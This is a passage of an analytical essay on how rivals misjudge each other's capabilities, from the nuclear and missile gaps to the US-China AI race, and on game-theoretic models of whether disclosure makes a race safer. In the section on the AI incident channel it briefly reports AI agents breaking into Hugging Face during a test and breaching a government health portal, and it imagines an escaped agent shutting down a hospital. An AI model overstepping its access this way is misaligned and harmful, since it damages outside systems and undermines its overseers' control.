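Conant's estimate was wrong but understandable. He had very little evidence from inside Germany, the Germans had started early, and a German bomb might have decided the war. A more serious failure came later, when evidence against the estimate did not lead American leaders to reconsider the project it had justified. By early 1944 British intelligence doubted that Germany had a large bomb project, and that November an American mission in Strasbourg found papers showing that it didn't. Few of the scientists building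 the American bomb learned of this at the time. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who did hear that the Germans had given up, left the project at the end of the year, because he had joined out of fear of a German bomb. The work continued because American leaders by then had other reasons for wanting the bomb, and the United States dropped two on Japan three months after Germany surrendered.

### The first Soviet test

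In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and would most probably have one by mid-1953. Soviet scientists tested one on 29 August 1949. An American weather plane picked up radioactive dust from the test on 3 September, but a CIA memorandum repeated the old dates on 20 September, apparently because nobody had told the people who wrote it about the dust. President Truman announced the test three days later.

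The estimate was mainly at fault. Analysts thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium, and they didn't know that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Moscow the design of the American plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet bomb copied. But readers who remembered only the "most probable" date were wrong by almost four years, while those who planned for the earliest date were wrong by less than one.

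Truman made hurried decisions after the first Soviet atomic test. In January 1950 he announced that the United States would continue work on a hydrogen bomb, although the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers had opposed a crash programme. In April his officials proposed a large military build-up, which he funded after the Korean War began in June. A correct forecast of the Soviet test might have led to the same decisions, but Truman would have had years rather than months to consider them.

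### The bomber and missile gaps

In July 1955 the Soviet air force flew what looked like a large number of its new Bison bombers over an air show near Moscow. The same aircraft had probably circled and flown past again. American analysts estimated how many heavy bombers Soviet factories could build, and over the next year they projected 600 to 800 by about 1960. Congress added roughly $900 million to the US Air Force's budget. At the end of the decade, the Soviet Union had fewer than 200 heavy bombers.

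The analysts had assumed that Moscow would build as many bombers as its factories could make. The US air force, which tended to give the highest figures, also wanted more bombers of its own. From July 1956 the CIA's U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet bomber bases, and the pictures showed far fewer Bison bombers than expected. Analysts began to cut their projections, but the flights were secret, so the public couldn't learn why.

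A similar scare about missiles began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed as an intercontinental missile. In August 1958 American agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1960 the air force estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 by the middle of 1961, while the CIA estimated 150 and the army and navy 50. In September 1961 a new estimate cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four, and the United States already had dozens.

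U-2 flights had found no missile bases apart from test sites, which gave President Eisenhower reason to doubt that there was a missile gap. But they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so he could not disprove it. In August 1960, the secret Corona satellite programme returned its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. Over the following year, further film covered most of the places where missiles were likely to be.

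Eisenhower kept this evidence secret because the U-2 flights violated Soviet airspace and admitting to them would have caused a diplomatic crisis. The crisis came anyway in May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a U-2. Even then, publishing the photographs would have shown the Soviets what American cameras could see and therefore what to hide. Meanwhile, John F. Kennedy campaigned for president claiming that Eisenhower had let the Soviets get ahead. Soon after Kennedy took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters privately that there was no missile gap, and the White House disowned the remark. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that American nuclear forces were much stronger than the Soviet Union's, without mentioning satellites.

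The estimates were wrong until 1961, and Eisenhower's silence made it easier for others to exploit them. But some historians think that when Gilpatric publicly corrected them, he exposed Soviet weakness so plainly that he helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba a year later. The United States also continued its build-up after the correction and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

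Intelligence agencies sometimes underestimate rivals too. Historians remember the bomber and missile gaps because the estimates were so wrong, but in the 1960s the same agencies predicted too few Soviet missiles, perhaps partly because the missile gap had embarrassed them.

### The surprise at DeepSeek's R1

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said the United States was two or three years ahead of China in AI. Eight months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day.

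There had been plenty of public warning. DeepSeek had started a price war among Chinese AI companies in May 2024 and released a preview of R1 in November. In December it published V3, the model R1 is based on, with a detailed technical report. Specialist newsletters such as ChinaTalk had covered the company for months. Analysts who followed Chinese AI closely were therefore less surprised than investors and officials. This suggests that the main problem was that investors and officials had not heard the warnings, or had not listened to them.

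Some of the first reactions then erred in the opposite direction. Many people heard that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI for under $6 million, but that figure covered only the final training run of V3, not earlier research or chip purchases. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in chips. Investors who sold Nvidia shares feared efficient models would reduce demand for its products, but by July 2025 Nvidia was worth over $4 trillion, more than before its shares fell.

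Others concluded that American export controls had failed. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so R1 was a poor test of the later, tighter rules. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also said in 2024 that the company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had a less dramatic reaction that held up better. He wrote that month that DeepSeek's V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, at a lower cost, and that falling costs were normal in AI. Amodei ran a competing company and was arguing for export controls, but most later measurements of the gap fell in or near that range. The idea that China was close behind also outlasted the idea that it had caught up.

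### How China sees American progress

Much less is public about what China's leaders believe. The minister of state security has warned about the hacking abilities of American models, which at least shows that officials take those models seriously. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said the gap might be widening. Chinese executives who want more chips and money have reasons to sound pessimistic, and American executives have similar reasons to sound alarmed about China.

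Chinese scholars have written more about what the United States wants. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University essay collection, Lu Chuanying argues that Washington began systematically preparing for AGI in 2016 with a report from the Obama administration. But that report said private-sector experts thought general AI was at least decades away, and that long-term worries about it should have little effect on current policy. Lu also describes the Stargate data-centre project as the cornerstone of a government order of January 2025. Stargate is a private venture, which OpenAI and its partners announced a week after President Biden signed an order on AI infrastructure.

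Jervis wrote in 1976 that governments tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and better planned than it is, so they can mistake separate decisions for a single strategy. Americans make this error if they treat DeepSeek's ambition to build AGI as evidence that Beijing shares it.

Another contributor, Qi Haotian, writes that both militaries fear falling behind and could "win the race but lose security". Qi thinks this is more than a security dilemma, because each side also wants to use AI to improve its position. If so, reassurance alone would not end the competition, since each government would be partly right about the other's ambitions.

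### Whether believing in a race can create one

The American case for racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, assumes that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. It also assumes that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if both assumptions hold, a rival that saw the leader about to succeed would have good reason to attack the leader's data centres first.

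The leader could escape that danger in three ways. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but this contradicts the assumption that governments do. The project might stay secret, which Katzke and Futerman think is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Or the rival might believe it could still win, in which case the race is close and the leader may lose. They add that a race would leave less time to learn to control the AI, and that whoever did control it could threaten democracy at home.

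They conclude that the two governments face a "trust dilemma". Each would prefer that neither side races, and will race only if it believes the other will. A false belief that the other will race is therefore enough to start a race that neither wanted.

This argument is weaker if AI gives a gradual advantage, because a rival could then keep up by developing its own and would have less reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman also assume that inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That now looks doubtful, because companies build their most advanced models with much the same chips, data centres and methods as their commercial products.

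Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply a similar argument to China. They say China isn't obviously racing to superintelligence, at least in public, and that neither China nor the United States shows the level of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. But China may feel compelled to race if enough Americans insist that a race is under way. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

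Rendall and colleagues suspect that some of those people are deliberately inflating the threat. They compare technology companies that lobby for pro-racing policies with earlier groups that had inside information and stood to gain from alarm. The US air force's bomber estimates are a fair comparison, although a group that stands to gain from alarm can still be right. Rendall and colleagues also point out that the US government's behaviour is inconsistent, because a government intent on racing would be unlikely to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

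The history of the atomic bomb gives their argument some support. Americans began their project because they feared a race with Germany that was barely happening, and that project started a real race with the Soviet Union. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing about fission. He inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to tell Stalin. The Soviet Union soon began a small project, and Stalin made it a top priority after the United States bombed Hiroshima. A Chinese analyst could draw a similar conclusion today when American companies stop publishing their methods or keep their best models to themselves.

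### The cost of underrating a real rival

China's public behaviour is weak evidence that it isn't racing, since a government racing in secret might behave the same way in public. The Soviet Union did this with biological weapons. The United States gave up its own in 1969, and in 1972 both countries, along with others, signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. Western agencies had suspicions but did not grasp the programme's size until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

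Western governments underrated what the Soviet Union could do, but at least some Soviet officials also misjudged the United States. Ken Alibek, one of the Soviet programme's most senior managers, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was secretly continuing its own programme, when it had in fact stopped. Alibek changed his mind only after visiting former American weapons sites in 1991.

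Underestimating a rival in AI could be harder to recover from than the surprise of the Soviet atomic test in 1949. The United States still had far more bombs after that test, and it had years to respond. If the first superintelligence gave a decisive advantage, a country that discovered its mistake late might have no time to respond. Rendall and colleagues accept that a rival could win and list this among their three dangers.

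Governments can guard against both underestimating and overestimating a rival, because precautions differ in how much harm they do if the fear behind them is mistaken. Protecting models from theft and repairing weak computer networks are useful if China is racing and threaten nobody if it isn't. Collecting more intelligence is also fairly safe, provided the rival doesn't mistake it for preparation for an attack. Cutting safety tests or announcing a national crash programme could do great harm if the rival isn't racing, so these steps should require stronger evidence.

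### What simulation games can show

No AI race has yet run to its end, so researchers have simulated one. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) ran 43 games of a role-playing exercise called *Intelligence Rising* between September 2020 and July 2024, which they describe in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and how to divide its research effort, and it can keep either secret. A facilitator decides what happens, and dice settle some of the outcomes, including whether the final AI is safe.

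In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing, often shortly after learning accurate information about the leader's progress through spying. Katzke and Futerman derive this danger from theory. Attempts to negotiate near the end usually failed. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or to develop AI together, secret cheating was common.

No team delayed using its most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game. Pausing earlier, before anyone had built such an AI, often led to better results. The facilitators also noticed that building up military forces could be less destabilising than building up hacking power. They suggest this was because players could see armies growing but often couldn't see hacking power growing.

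These results are weak evidence of how likely a war over AI is. The designers of the game also ran it, decided the effects of players' actions and wrote the paper. The rules gave teams conditions for winning, which may have encouraged them to race. Facilitators filled in a report for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from memory. Of the games whose location the paper gives, most took place in Britain, the United States and the rest of Europe, and none in China. The paper reports that players acting as China took safety at least as seriously as those acting as the United States. This reflects how mostly Western players imagine China, which might be a misperception.

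Games are better at uncovering moves that planners have overlooked, such as a last-turn theft that erases a long lead. They could also test some of the claims about disclosure. Facilitators could give half the teams an accurate estimate of the gap and the other half an exaggerated one, then see whether the second group cut more corners on safety or attacked more often. The 43 games were not set up this way.

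### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Analysts in 1961 could settle the missile gap by counting launchers in photographs. Rendall and colleagues note that AI can't be counted as easily as planes or missiles, so they fear that two governments could reach different conclusions about who is stronger and go to war, each expecting to win. Stealing AI also helps a rival faster than stealing nuclear secrets did. Fuchs's secrets probably saved the Soviet Union a year or two, but it still had to build reactors and factories. A thief who copies a finished AI model can run it as soon as enough chips are available.

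AI analysts can test a rival's released products within days, whereas the CIA could not test Soviet missiles itself. Four years passed between Sputnik and Gilpatric's speech, but the exaggerated claims about R1 began to lose credibility within weeks. For unreleased models, analysts may be closer to Conant's position in 1942, when he had reasonable fears but only a few informants.

AI also advances faster than missile technology did. A new missile took years to develop and deploy, so an estimate of Soviet missiles stayed useful for much longer than an estimate of the AI gap does.

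Finally, governments ran the nuclear projects, while private companies build today's most advanced AI. These companies compete with rivals at home as well as abroad, so an American lab may hurry to keep up with another American lab but cite China as the reason. Like Khrushchev, the companies have reasons to exaggerate, but they also have to sell products that customers can try. A president who wants to reassure Beijing can't simply promise that American companies will slow down, and Beijing may not believe that the president lacks the power to make them.

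### Talking to the rival

Rivals can also try to correct misperceptions by talking directly. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons, as Xiao and colleagues recount. In May 2026, Xi and President Trump agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue on AI between their governments. The first session was held in September as part of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

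During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their accounts of the agreement differed even on what to call the technology. The White House said both sides would now refer to AI as "super intelligence", Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, called it artificial intelligence in its announcement, *Urgent* (2026).

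The incident channel is mainly a way to keep governments from overestimating a rival's hostility. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing might think the United States had attacked. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua warns that governments may increasingly mistake technical failures for hostile acts. Such failures are already happening. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and another that breached an Australian government health portal.

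A quick warning could prevent a crisis if Beijing believed it. But a government that had attacked deliberately would also claim the attack was an accident, so the warning would need to include evidence, such as the agent's logs. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Triolo added that whether the channel survived would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

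The details of the dialogue were still unsettled in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected it to include sharing methods for testing models. A week later, the promised November round was still pending and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements released after the talks include this agreement, so there is no public text to consult if the two sides later remember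 it differently.

The talks do much less to correct errors in judging capability. If both countries tested models in the same way, they would have fewer disputes about what a score means, but sharing methods doesn't oblige either side to share results. Nuclear negotiators exchanged figures only after ten years of talks, when the Soviet Union officially stated in the SALT II treaty of 1979 how many strategic weapons it had. American satellites could check most of those numbers. The equivalent for AI would be an account of each country's unreleased models, which satellites couldn't confirm. Chris McGuire, a former official on the National Security Council, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this makes any cooperation harder. McGuire still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

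American officials have also simply tried to reassure China. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that the United States was not seeking the "strangulation of China" or regime change, and that Chinese officials understood this. But he also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Americans can see those restrictions as a precaution against a rival that may be hostile, but a Chinese official who already suspects American motives is likely to give the restrictions more weight than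 Colby's words.

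## Whether knowing a rival's position makes a race safer

Suppose the American and Chinese governments each learned exactly how advanced the other's AI was. If the gap were wide, the leader could do more safety testing without losing its lead, and the other side might give up trying to catch up. If the gap were narrow, both might cut their testing to get ahead. Since 2013, researchers have used game theory to work out which effect is stronger. Their models only show what follows from certain assumptions, so the percentages below are not forecasts of an AI disaster. But the models help identify which facts about a race determine whether disclosure makes it safer.

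### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

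A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

The paper compares three cases. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own capability. In the third, the public case, every team knows every team's capability.

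The public case is the easiest to work out for two teams. Call the leader's advantage in capability D, and suppose that the leader chooses safety s. The second team can win only if its own safety is below s − D, so its chance of success would be just under s − D. If it lets the leader win instead, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s × (1 − e) to the second team. The second team therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as:

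> s − D ≤ s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D ÷ e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so under Armstrong and colleagues' rule it sets its safety at its lead divided by the enmity (D ÷ e), or at 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. With enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the risk of disaster is 75%. The second team then gets 0.05 whether it undercuts the leader (0.25 − 0.2) or lets the leader win (0.25 × 0.2), so it would do better by undercutting if the leader were any safer. With the same enmity and a lead of 0.6, safety rises to 0.75 and the risk falls to 25%.

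To find the overall risk, the authors average over all the leads that could occur. They assume that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in ability tend to matter more than anything a team could gain by skimping on safety. For two teams with enmity of 0.8, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
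|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 37.5% | 0% |
| Only their own | 63.0% | 27.0% |
| Everyone's | 58.7% | 34.7% |

The race is safest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. A team that can't tell whether it is ahead has an even chance of winning without taking extra risk, and extra risk would make winning less valuable. Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones take big risks because they would probably lose otherwise. At one level of enmity between teams, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.5, while a team with a capability of 0.18 chooses 0.1.

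When capabilities are public knowledge, even a very capable leader has to take risks if its rival is close behind. If teams know only their own capability, a winner that takes large risks must be weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. As μ grows, the probability that both teams are weak falls faster than the probability that they are close in capability, so public knowledge is the most dangerous case when μ is 2.

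According to the paper's abstract, danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities, but its formulas give exceptions. When μ is 1, disclosing every team's capability to all teams is slightly safer than letting each team know only its own. At an enmity of 0.8, full disclosure is more dangerous only when μ exceeds about 1.54. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach.

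In 2013, "Racing to the Precipice" suggested that AI researchers were close to its case of complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That is less true now that companies and governments constantly test models. Governments today can choose between the paper's other two cases, in which teams know only their own capabilities or also know their rivals', so the comparison between those two matters most.

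### When luck affects who wins

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, even if its advantage is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. Two states choose their safety as before, with the same payoffs, but the higher score now only improves a state's chances:

> chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

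The number m is the race's decisiveness, or how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. A lead in score of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when m is 5 and 88% when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one, in which the leader always wins.

The effect is easiest to see when two states are equally capable and both know it. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by m/4 times that amount. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it already had a 50% chance of winning, and that victory is now less safe, which costs it half the amount of the cut. The gain and the cost balance when:

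> m × s × e ÷ 4 = 1 ÷ 2, so s = 2 ÷ (m × e)

With enmity of 0.8, two equal rivals choose safety of 0.25 if m is 10 and 0.5 if m is 5. If m is 2.5 or less, they take no risks at all. Solving the equations for unequal rivals as well gives the following risks of disaster when both sides know the gap:

| Lead in capability | m = 5 | m = 10 | Higher score always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
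| 0.2 | 47% | 70% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 27% | 38% | 25% |

Luck makes a close race much safer, because taking fewer precautions no longer guarantees victory. But it can make a race with a clear leader slightly more dangerous, because the weaker state, which takes fewer precautions, sometimes wins.

Disclosure therefore leads rivals who learn they are far apart to compete less, but leads those who learn they are close to cut their precautions to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. In their main example, where μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. Knowing nothing is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

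High decisiveness alone doesn't make public knowledge the more dangerous case, because μ matters too. If the higher score always wins and enmity is 0.9, the model's formulas make public knowledge more dangerous only when μ is above about 1.44. (The condition printed in the paper gives a higher threshold, but it doesn't follow from those formulas.)

The result differs from the 2013 one because the effect of luck on the danger depends on whether capabilities are public. When they are public, the danger comes mostly from near-ties, and close rivals become much more careful as soon as a small advantage no longer decides the race. When they are private, the danger comes from states that know they are weak. These states expect to be well behind any rival they could beat only by taking risks, so a slightly larger role for luck hardly changes their behaviour.

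It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low in the early stages of research, when nobody knows which methods will work, and rises as the remaining steps become clear. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026) models the race with a similar formula, in which even the smallest advantage guarantees victory once technological uncertainty disappears. A government that expects years of uncertain research should therefore worry less about publishing the gap than one that thinks superintelligence is a few known steps away. If two rivals disagree about this, the one that believes the race is decisive may cut corners even if it is wrong, and the other may feel it has to do the same.

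Emery-Xu and colleagues also apply their model to past races. They think the United States might have built fewer missiles after 1957 if Moscow had credibly revealed how few it had. This is possible, but the United States continued its build-up after it learned in 1961 that Moscow had few.

### When a laggard cuts corners

Both models give each side a single choice. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), instead lets two states learn as the race goes on. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Each state always knows how much the other has learned. A state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can deploy the technology with no risk of disaster, so states have a reason to be patient.

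In this model, a tie can be safer than a gap. Two states at the same level can both hope to win safely, but a state that has fallen behind may have to take risks to win. The draft compares the states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have little reason to cheat and those far behind give up, but a runner who is only somewhat behind could still win by cutting a corner.

In a simplified version of the laggard's choice, the decision depends on enmity. Suppose the laggard expects to lose unless it acts now, and has one attempt with a technology it barely understands. The attempt has a 19% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 70% chance of achieving nothing. The laggard counts a win as 0, a disaster as −1 and a loss as −e, where e is the level of enmity. If enmity is 0.8, waiting is worth −0.8 and the attempt is worth −0.11 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.67, so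 the laggard makes the attempt. If enmity is 0.3, waiting is worth −0.3 and the attempt −0.32, so it waits.

The same logic holds in the full model. A gap is more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a decent chance of working. If either the enmity or that chance is low, the laggard holds back, and its catching up makes the race more dangerous. An estimate that a rival is six months behind is therefore reassuring only if the rival has little to gain from deploying what it already has.

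Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), how willing participants were to choose unsafe development depended on their position in the race and on what their rivals had done. Some kept choosing it even when they themselves faced a substantial risk. These results came from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, so they are only tentative evidence of how governments would behave.

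### When knowledge makes restraint possible

Rivals who can watch each other over time can also make deals. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), also a draft, studies a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops its own research. The name comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they don't build bombs.

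In the model, research produces AI advances at random, and one of these eventually turns out to be a transformative AI that gives its owner a lasting advantage. Research can also cause accidents that harm both sides. Under the deal, the laggard does no research, and the leader gives it one older discovery each time the leader makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

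The size of the gap determines whether both sides want the deal. In one worked example, a laggard one discovery behind refuses because it has a good chance of winning the race, and a leader three or more discoveries ahead refuses because it will probably win anyway. Both accept only when the gap is exactly two discoveries. This "Goldilocks effect" appears when the stakes are high and ordinary advances are fairly valuable. When ordinary advances are worth less, any sufficiently large gap prevents a race, because a distant laggard either accepts the deal or gives up without one. When they are worth too much, no gap prevents a race.

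A mistaken capability estimate could therefore prevent a deal that both sides would have wanted. If the true gap is two but the leader believes it is three, the leader will refuse to share.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race is often less reliable than sharing knowledge. The leader has less reason to keep paying as the gap widens, and a laggard that expects this may refuse the deal from the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise.

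The deal can hold even when monitoring is imperfect. Stafford and Trager find cases where it holds even though the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, for instance because transformative AI is still far off or accidents would be very damaging. In other cases, it holds even though the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered.

A deal of this kind between the United States and China looks unlikely at present. American policy restricts what China can get, and a leader that shares knowledge has to trust that the knowledge won't help the rival's army. Distillation also weakens the leader's bargaining position, since Chinese laboratories that can learn from American models without permission have less reason to offer restraint in return.

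Companies or governments could also agree to slow down without sharing anything. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The economists think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

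They find that when the risk of disaster is low, the firms race whatever they know about each other. When it is high enough, they can keep to a safe pace however slowly each learns what the other is doing. In between, restraint depends on how long a firm can hide its internal models. With some of the paper's parameter values and a constant risk in this middle range, keeping to the safe pace is worth 0.40 to each firm, while secretly racing ahead is worth 0.36 if the rival notices at once and 0.44 if it never notices. So an intelligence agency that discovers unreleased models sooner can help hold an agreement together.

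But the same economists also show that better monitoring can backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that race until they decide to stop for good, each unsure whether the other is the kind of firm that would ever stop. Faster detection means each firm loses less by waiting to see the other stop first. If trust is moderate, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore prevent an outcome in which both would have stopped at once, though a large enough improvement restores it.

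These results depend on each side being able to respond to what it learns. In the 2013 model, the teams choose only once, so information can't help them punish cheating. Stafford and Trager add that information is harmful in that model because teams know exactly what they must do to beat each other, and doing slightly more wins everything. They expect knowledge about rivals to be more useful as long as nobody knows the precise steps to transformative AI.

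### Common knowledge and one-sided knowledge

In the public case of these models, the gap is common knowledge, meaning that both sides know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. A secret briefing to the American president informs only one side, without the other knowing.

Suppose two teams in the 2013 model have enmity of 0.8 and each knows only its own capability. The leader, with capability of 0.9, chooses safety of 0.5, which gives it a score of 0.4. Its rival, with capability of 0.7, chooses safety of 0.39 and scores 0.31. The leader wins, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

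Now suppose the leader's spies secretly discover the rival's capability. The leader realises that it needs a score of only just over 0.31, so it can raise its safety to almost 0.59, which lowers the risk to 41%.

If the rival's spies make the discovery instead, the rival sees that it can win by cutting its safety to just under 0.3. It would then have almost a 30% chance of success, which is worth more to it than the 0.1 it gets from letting the leader win. The risk rises to 70%.

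The table repeats the calculation for a weaker rival, with capability of 0.3:

| Who knows the gap | Narrow lead (0.9 against 0.7) | Wide lead (0.9 against 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team | 50% | 50% |
| Only the leader, secretly | 41% | 23% |
| Only the rival, secretly | 70% | 50% |
| Both, as common knowledge | 75% | 25% |

In these examples, telling only the leader is the safest option whether the lead is narrow or wide. Telling both sides is nearly as safe when the lead is wide, but it is the worst option when the lead is narrow. A weak rival can't win even if it takes no precautions, so telling it the truth doesn't change the outcome.

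The benefit of telling the leader depends on secrecy. A leader that has relaxed until it is barely ahead can lose to a rival that finds out and gives up a little of its own safety. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that information can have negative value in such situations. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives examples in which an AI adviser that knows the true situation leaves the side it is trying to help worse off, because the opponent knows the adviser exists and changes its plans. That side would sometimes do better if the adviser could commit in advance to revealing nothing, but such a promise isn't credible because the adviser will have an incentive to share what it learns.

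The calculation also assumes that the leader starts out uncertain about its lead rather than wrong about it. Officials who are sure they are 18 months ahead may be taking their time over safety, and a secret briefing that puts the lead at six months could make them hurry. Officials who wrongly believe they are level would have reason to slow down on learning that they are ahead. The effect of a briefing therefore depends on what officials believed before it, which the models leave out.

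### What the models assume

All of these models treat each competitor as a single decision-maker, but the American side is a government and several competing companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model, acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be in the race, though it argues that its main result would still hold. In the 2013 model, with enmity of 0.8, μ of 1 and public knowledge, the risk of disaster rises from 59% with two teams to 79% with five, because the best team is more likely to have someone close behind it. American companies may feel less enmity towards each other than towards Chinese ones. Even so, if a company's nearest American competitor is a month behind, learning that China is six months behind won't give it much more time for testing.

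The models also assume that information about the gap is accurate. Suppose the true lead is 0.6 but the leader believes it is 0.2. With enmity of 0.8, the leader will choose safety of 0.25 when it could have won with 0.75, which triples the risk of disaster from 25% to 75%. If the leader makes the opposite mistake, it will choose safety of 0.75 with a true lead of only 0.2. A rival that notices can then win with safety of just under 0.55. The risk of disaster is about 45%, compared with 75% if both had known the true lead, but the leader loses the race. In this model, overestimating a rival therefore endangers the world more than underestimating it, which mainly harms the leader.

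Rivals must also believe what they are told. A leader wants its rival to think the gap is too wide to close, so it has a motive to exaggerate, and the rival has a reason to discount its claims. Releasing a model for others to test is more convincing than an announcement. But a release reveals abilities the rival can copy, and it doesn't show what the leader is still holding back.

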